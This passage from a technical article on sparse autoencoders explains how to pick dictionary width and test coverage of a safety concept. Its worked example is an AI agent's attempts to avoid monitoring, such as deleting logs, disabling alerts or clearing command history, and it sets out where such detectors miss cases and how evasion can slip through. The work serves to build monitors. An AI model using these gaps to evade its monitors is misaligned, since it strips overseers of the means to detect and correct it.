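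The method works much less well if the concept has no shared direction. Suppose five kinds of deception are equally common, never occur together and have perpendicular directions. The method then erases their average direction, which leaves 80% of each kind's own direction in place. A linear probe trained to separate deception from everything else would fail, but the model could still use each kind of deception. Removing all five requires labels for each kind, and a sixth, unlabelled kind stays untouched if its direction is perpendicular to the other five.

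The main argument for keeping the dictionary is that training an SAE needs no labels, so it may have latents for kinds of deception that nobody thought to collect examples of. But this argument is weaker for suppression than for discovery, because all the unlearning studies described here used labelled text to select their latents. A dictionary helps with unlabelled cases only if the selected latents also fire on them. A broad latent in a narrow dictionary might fire on them more often than a specific latent in a wide one, which is another reason not to assume that wider is better.

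Someone with unlabeled text from the right field can also train a dictionary on that field alone. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, did this with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones of similar width. Medical concepts that are rare in general text appear more often in medical text, so they are more likely to get latents without a wider dictionary. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better coverage, and a dictionary trained on one field may behave unpredictably on dangerous requests that look like something else.

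## How can a width be chosen and its coverage checked for one safety-relevant concept?

No published standard exists for choosing an SAE's width for a particular concept, and Hatua and colleagues leave selection methods to future work. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have tested separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Collect varied examples of the concept and near misses, and reserve some of both for a final test.
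2. Take dictionaries of several widths, each at several values of L0.
3. For each dictionary, plot the scores of *k*-sparse probes against *k*.
4. Search for fragments by label, by alignment with a linear probe and by ablation effect.
5. Ablate the whole group of fragments and check the model's output.
6. Train a fresh linear probe on what remains.
7. Repeat the measurements on the reserved examples and on unfamiliar kinds of text.

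Someone also has to decide in advance how many misses and false alarms are acceptable. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick whichever measure makes their existing dictionary look best.

### Examples and near misses

Suppose the concept is an AI agent's attempt to avoid monitoring. The positive examples should include agents that delete logs, disable alerts or plan to do so later, in several formats and languages. The negative examples should include near misses, such as an agent that turns off a faulty alert because a user asked, or a news report about surveillance. Without them, a latent that responds to computer security in general would look like a good detector.

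The text around a positive example can affect an SAE's latents more than the example's wording does. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts and measured how the latents of 27 SAEs responded. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or changing the format caused larger recurring changes than small edits to words or punctuation. Positives that differ only in wording are therefore an easy test of coverage, even if there are a thousand of them.

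A language model can write more positive examples when they are scarce. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, asked for ten similar ones, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share that made it fire. Asking for all ten at once gave more varied passages than asking for one at a time. Human judges found the generated passages indistinguishable from the real examples 83% of the time when the latent fired and 79% of the time when it did not.

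A test of a concept's coverage should start from examples labelled as containing the concept rather than examples that activate a latent, since the latter leave out everything the latent misses. All rewordings of a passage should also go in the same set, either the one used for the search or the one used for the final test.

### Dictionaries to compare

Gemma Scope includes public dictionaries of different widths to practise on. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at six widths, doubling from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They used the same sparsity penalties at every width, so anyone comparing widths still has to match L0, for example by picking the dictionaries closest to an L0 of 50, 100 and 200 at each width.

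The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so the step from 16,000 to 32,000 latents changes the amount of training data as well as the width. The million-latent dictionaries for the same layers are not part of the series because they were trained with different penalties and on 16 billion tokens. The dictionaries in the series were also trained on base models, while most safety applications involve chat models. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model dictionaries raised the model's loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat version did.

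The widest dictionary in such a series is likely to have less reliable latents than the narrower ones. In Gemma Scope, Tian and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in seven other sets of SAEs with L0 held near 80, including Matryoshka SAEs. So even latents with narrow meanings miss some cases of those meanings. A good description didn't guarantee high sensitivity, since 82 of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the new passages.

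That study left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, which probably excludes most latents for rare hazards. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) does include rare latents. Their sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as width grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents on GPT-2, while the sensitivity of common latents fell from 0.998 to 0.956. However, L0 also rose with width, so either could have caused these drops.

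### Finding the fragments

The *k*-sparse probes give a rough idea of how many latents the concept needs at each width. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a better measure to plot than F1, with the recall of a linear probe on the whole activation drawn as a ceiling. A curve that flattens well below the ceiling suggests that the concept is split into many small fragments or that the dictionary hardly represents it. The probe can also give a negative weight to a latent, so that the latent's inactivity counts as evidence for the concept. A high score therefore does not guarantee coverage, which has to be counted separately.

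Labels are a reasonable starting point for finding a concept's fragments, but they aren't enough on their own. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) monitored Gemma Scope latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" while language models lied in a game. Most of these latents did not activate, and only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. This result alone doesn't show whether other latents represented the deception or the model had no clear representation of it. A linear probe on the same activations would help distinguish these two explanations.

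A better search starts from the positives that the current group misses. On each one, latent *i* contributes

*z*ᵢ(*u* · *d*ᵢ)

to the probe's direction *u*, where *z*ᵢ is the latent's value and *d*ᵢ its decoder direction. Ranking latents by this product would find the "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues described, because its high value makes up for a cosine similarity of only 0.12. Ablating the top few one at a time then shows which of them affect the model's output. The search can stop when the group meets the target, or when each new latent adds more false alarms than the application can tolerate.

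Random groups of latents with the same firing rates as the chosen group provide a useful baseline for coverage. If ten unrelated latents each fire independently on 1% of tokens, at least one of them fires on about 10% of tokens, but on nearly every passage of 100 tokens. A group of latents can therefore cover 100% of passages about a concept without being related to it.

### Ablating the group and probing again

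Call the selected group *S*. Ablating it changes the activation to

*x*′ = *x* − Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the latents in *S*. This keeps the reconstruction error in the activation, as Chanin and colleagues did in their ablations, so any change in the output comes from the group and not from flaws elsewhere in the dictionary. The output should change on the positives and stay about the same on the near misses.

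The next step is to train a new linear probe on *x*′, because the old probe reads only one direction and the concept may also be present in others. If the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of near misses, a probe with no information about the concept would flag about 1% of positives. A rate well above that means the ablation did not remove all of the concept.

If the selected latents miss part of the concept, training the probe separately on the reconstruction error and on the contributions of the unselected latents shows where that part is. If it is in the unselected latents, the search missed some fragments of the concept. If it is in the error, searching this dictionary further won't help, but a wider dictionary or one trained on more relevant text might.

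A fresh probe can also understate coverage. Ablation sometimes removes too much, which leaves positives with an unusual negative value that a probe can detect even if the model doesn't use it. The probe can overstate coverage if the model has already copied the concept to later tokens, which this ablation doesn't reach. The probe therefore complements the test of the model's output but can't replace it.

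### Linking dictionaries of different widths

Psychologists have a method for tracking how factors change as more are extracted. Goldberg (2006), in *Doing it all Bass-Ackwards*, extracts one factor, then two, then three and so on, and computes each person's score on every factor. Correlating the scores from each step with those from the next shows which broad factors divide and which stay the same. The title refers to working from the broadest factor down, whereas hierarchical analyses usually start with the narrow factors.

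*Improving hierarchical models of individual differences* (Forbes, 2023) extended the method to compare all levels with one another. One reason is that if A correlates 0.9 with B and B correlates 0.9 with C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. *Reproducing Forbes (2023)*, a guide to the ackwards software package, repeats the analysis on 155 mental health symptoms in 3,175 Australians. The ten levels have 55 components, but 37 are near copies of components at other levels, which leaves 18 distinct ones.

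The same approach works for dictionaries if someone runs them on the same tokens and compares when their latents fire. Waller showed in *A general method for computing hierarchical component structures by Goldberg's Bass-Ackwards method* that simple matrix equations give the links between levels of components. SAEs have no equivalent equations, because a latent's value depends on a threshold as well as a weighted sum.

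Correlations are also a poor way to find small fragments. Suppose a general latent in a narrow dictionary fires on 1% of tokens, and a specific latent in a wide one fires on 0.01%, only when the general latent also fires. Their correlation is only about 0.10. A more informative measure is how often the general latent fires when the specific one does, which in this example is 100% of the time.

This suggests a way to find absorbed cases. Researchers can collect the positives on which the narrow dictionary's general latent fires but its counterpart in the wide dictionary does not, and list the wide dictionary's latents that fire on them. Any latent that appears often is a candidate fragment, whatever its label. Nobody seems to have tested this on a safety-relevant concept, and it works only if the narrow dictionary has a general latent for the concept.

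The links do not prove that the model itself has a hierarchy. Replication Index's *Goldberg's Fake Hierarchical Factor Analysis* argues that the method is misleading for studying hierarchical structure, and the ackwards guide describes the result as a series of linked solutions, not a fitted hierarchical model. A description of which latents replace which is enough for finding fragments.

### When do two units count as the same?

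Psychologists compare factors from different samples with Tucker's congruence coefficient. If *a* and *b* are the loadings of the same variables on two factors, it is

φ = Σ*a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / √(Σ*a*ⱼ² · Σ*b*ⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings, the same calculation as the cosine similarity between two decoder directions. By one common convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 mean fair similarity and values above 0.95 mean the factors are practically equal. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes proposed cutoffs from 0.80 to 0.95 as mostly rules of thumb.

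SAE researchers often treat two latents as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In thousands of dimensions, that is far above what chance would produce, but it is too low to detect absorption. A child latent that has completely absorbed its parent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a clean child latent, so the two count as the same. A stricter cutoff would separate the child latents but not the parent latents, whose decoder directions can be identical even though one of them fails to fire on the child's cases. Comparing coverage therefore requires comparing when the latents fire.

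### Does another training run give the same result?

A factor that appears in only one sample is probably noise, so psychologists check whether it replicates. The ackwards guide *Replicability-Gated Hierarchies* uses retention rules only to suggest a range for the number of factors, then chooses the number within that range by checking replication. In its example, with 25 personality questions and 875 people, the rules suggest four to six factors. The analyst splits the people in half at random, fits each half separately, scores everyone with both solutions and correlates the scores. Over ten such splits, every factor had a median correlation of at least 0.92 in solutions with up to five factors. The weakest factor's median fell to 0.88 with six factors and 0.58 with seven, so the guide keeps five.

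With billions of tokens, splitting the data would change little. The random seed used to initialise an SAE causes more variation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. The share fell as dictionaries got wider. One run had an easily described latent for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, but the other had nothing similar.

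Leask and colleagues found a counterpart for 94% of latents, but they used ReLU SAEs, which are more stable than TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, using only their decoder directions. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

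Ignoring unstable latents would be risky, because latents for a rare hazard could easily be among them. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run, although the individual directions differ. Two runs could therefore split a concept into different fragments and still cover the same cases.

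The test for one concept is to retrain the dictionary with several seeds, repeat the whole search each time and compare the coverage of the resulting groups. Gemma Scope can't be used for this, because Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same seed. The result may also depend on the SAE design. On Pythia 160M, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an agreement between seeds of 0.67 for small Matryoshka SAEs and 0.78 for TopK, so Matryoshka SAEs, which best resist absorption, may be less reproducible.

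Although agreement between seeds doesn't rule out absorption, it helps rule out patterns that come only from the SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds, though their descriptions could still score well.

### A hypothetical example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone wants to suppress an agent's attempts to avoid monitoring and has SAEs with 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents, each with an L0 of about 100. The final test has 600 positives and 6,000 near misses, with one marked token in each. The fresh probe's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of near misses. The last column comes from a separate set of positives in program code and in other languages.

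| Width | Latents selected | Positives caught | False alarms | Coverage | Precision | Positives a fresh probe still detects | Coverage on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 2 | 540 | 360 | 90% | 60% | 45% | 84% |
| 65K | 5 | 582 | 65 | 97% | 90% | 12% | 88% |
| 262K | 14 | 546 | 11 | 91% | 98% | 22% | 71% |
| 262K, larger group | 31 | 582 | 201 | 97% | 74% | 11% | 76% |

The narrowest dictionary has no latent for the concept itself. Its two selected latents respond to secrecy and to surveillance, so they often fire on near misses. Much of the concept is in the reconstruction error, where the fresh probe detects it.

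With 262,000 latents, the dictionary has precise latents for deleting logs, disabling alerts and a dozen other forms of evasion. But the general latent does not fire when an agent clears its command history, because a latent for that command fires instead. The search examples included few such cases, so the first group of 14 left that latent out. The larger group includes it, along with other latents for routine system administration, and these latents cause most of the 201 false alarms.

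The middle width, 65K, is the best of the three here, although the widest, 262K, has the highest F1. The first group at 262K has an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.93 at 65K, but it misses 54 positives instead of 18. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test cases, since the 95% confidence intervals for coverage are about 88% to 93% at 262K and 95% to 98% at 65K. It could still be due to a favorable training seed at 65K. If two more 65K dictionaries trained with different seeds had coverages of 96% and 89%, the advantage would be much less certain.

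Even the best result is not good enough for an intervention that has to catch every case, because 18 attempts get through and a newly trained probe still detects 12% of positives after the ablation. It might be good enough for a monitor that alerts a person, unless a linear probe catches more positives with the same number of false alarms.

The precision figures also apply only to this test, where one case in eleven is positive. If the concept occurred on one token in 100,000 in real use and the group fired by mistake on one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every true one, and precision would be around 1%.

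### No misses in *n* examples

Even if a better group catches every positive in the final test, its true miss rate could be above zero. With *n* independent positives, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Independent positives, no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
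|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. If someone then adds a latent to catch the missed case, the same examples no longer count as a test, so a new limit requires new positive examples.

Independence is hard to achieve. If a language model writes a thousand passages from 50 starting cases, those passages may provide little more information than the 50 cases alone, in which case the limit would be closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

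The limit also holds only for the population that the positives came from, and a person who wants to get around the intervention will look for cases outside it. Even within that population, if the miss rate is 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

### How the procedure can fail

Most failures leave some sign in the measurements:

| What went wrong | How it shows |
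|---|---|
| The positives share a style or format | Coverage drops when someone rewrites them, and the group fires on harmless text in the same style |
| Differences in L0 look like effects of width | The ranking of widths changes at another L0 |
| Specific latents have absorbed the concept | The misses cluster on particular words or situations, and a narrower dictionary catches them |
| The selected latents contain parts of other concepts | Ablating the group changes the output on near misses |
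| The concept is in the reconstruction error | A fresh probe works on the error alone |
| The model represents the concept nonlinearly | A fresh linear probe finds nothing, but the behaviour continues |
| The dictionary had a lucky seed | Coverage falls when someone retrains it and repeats the search |
| Someone tuned the group on the final test | Coverage falls on newly collected positives |

If nobody thought to include a form of evasion among the positives, that form will go unnoticed, because the linear probe wasn't trained on it, the search for fragments didn't cover it and the final test doesn't contain it. The best precaution is to have people who took no part in the search write some of the final test's positives, without seeing the others.
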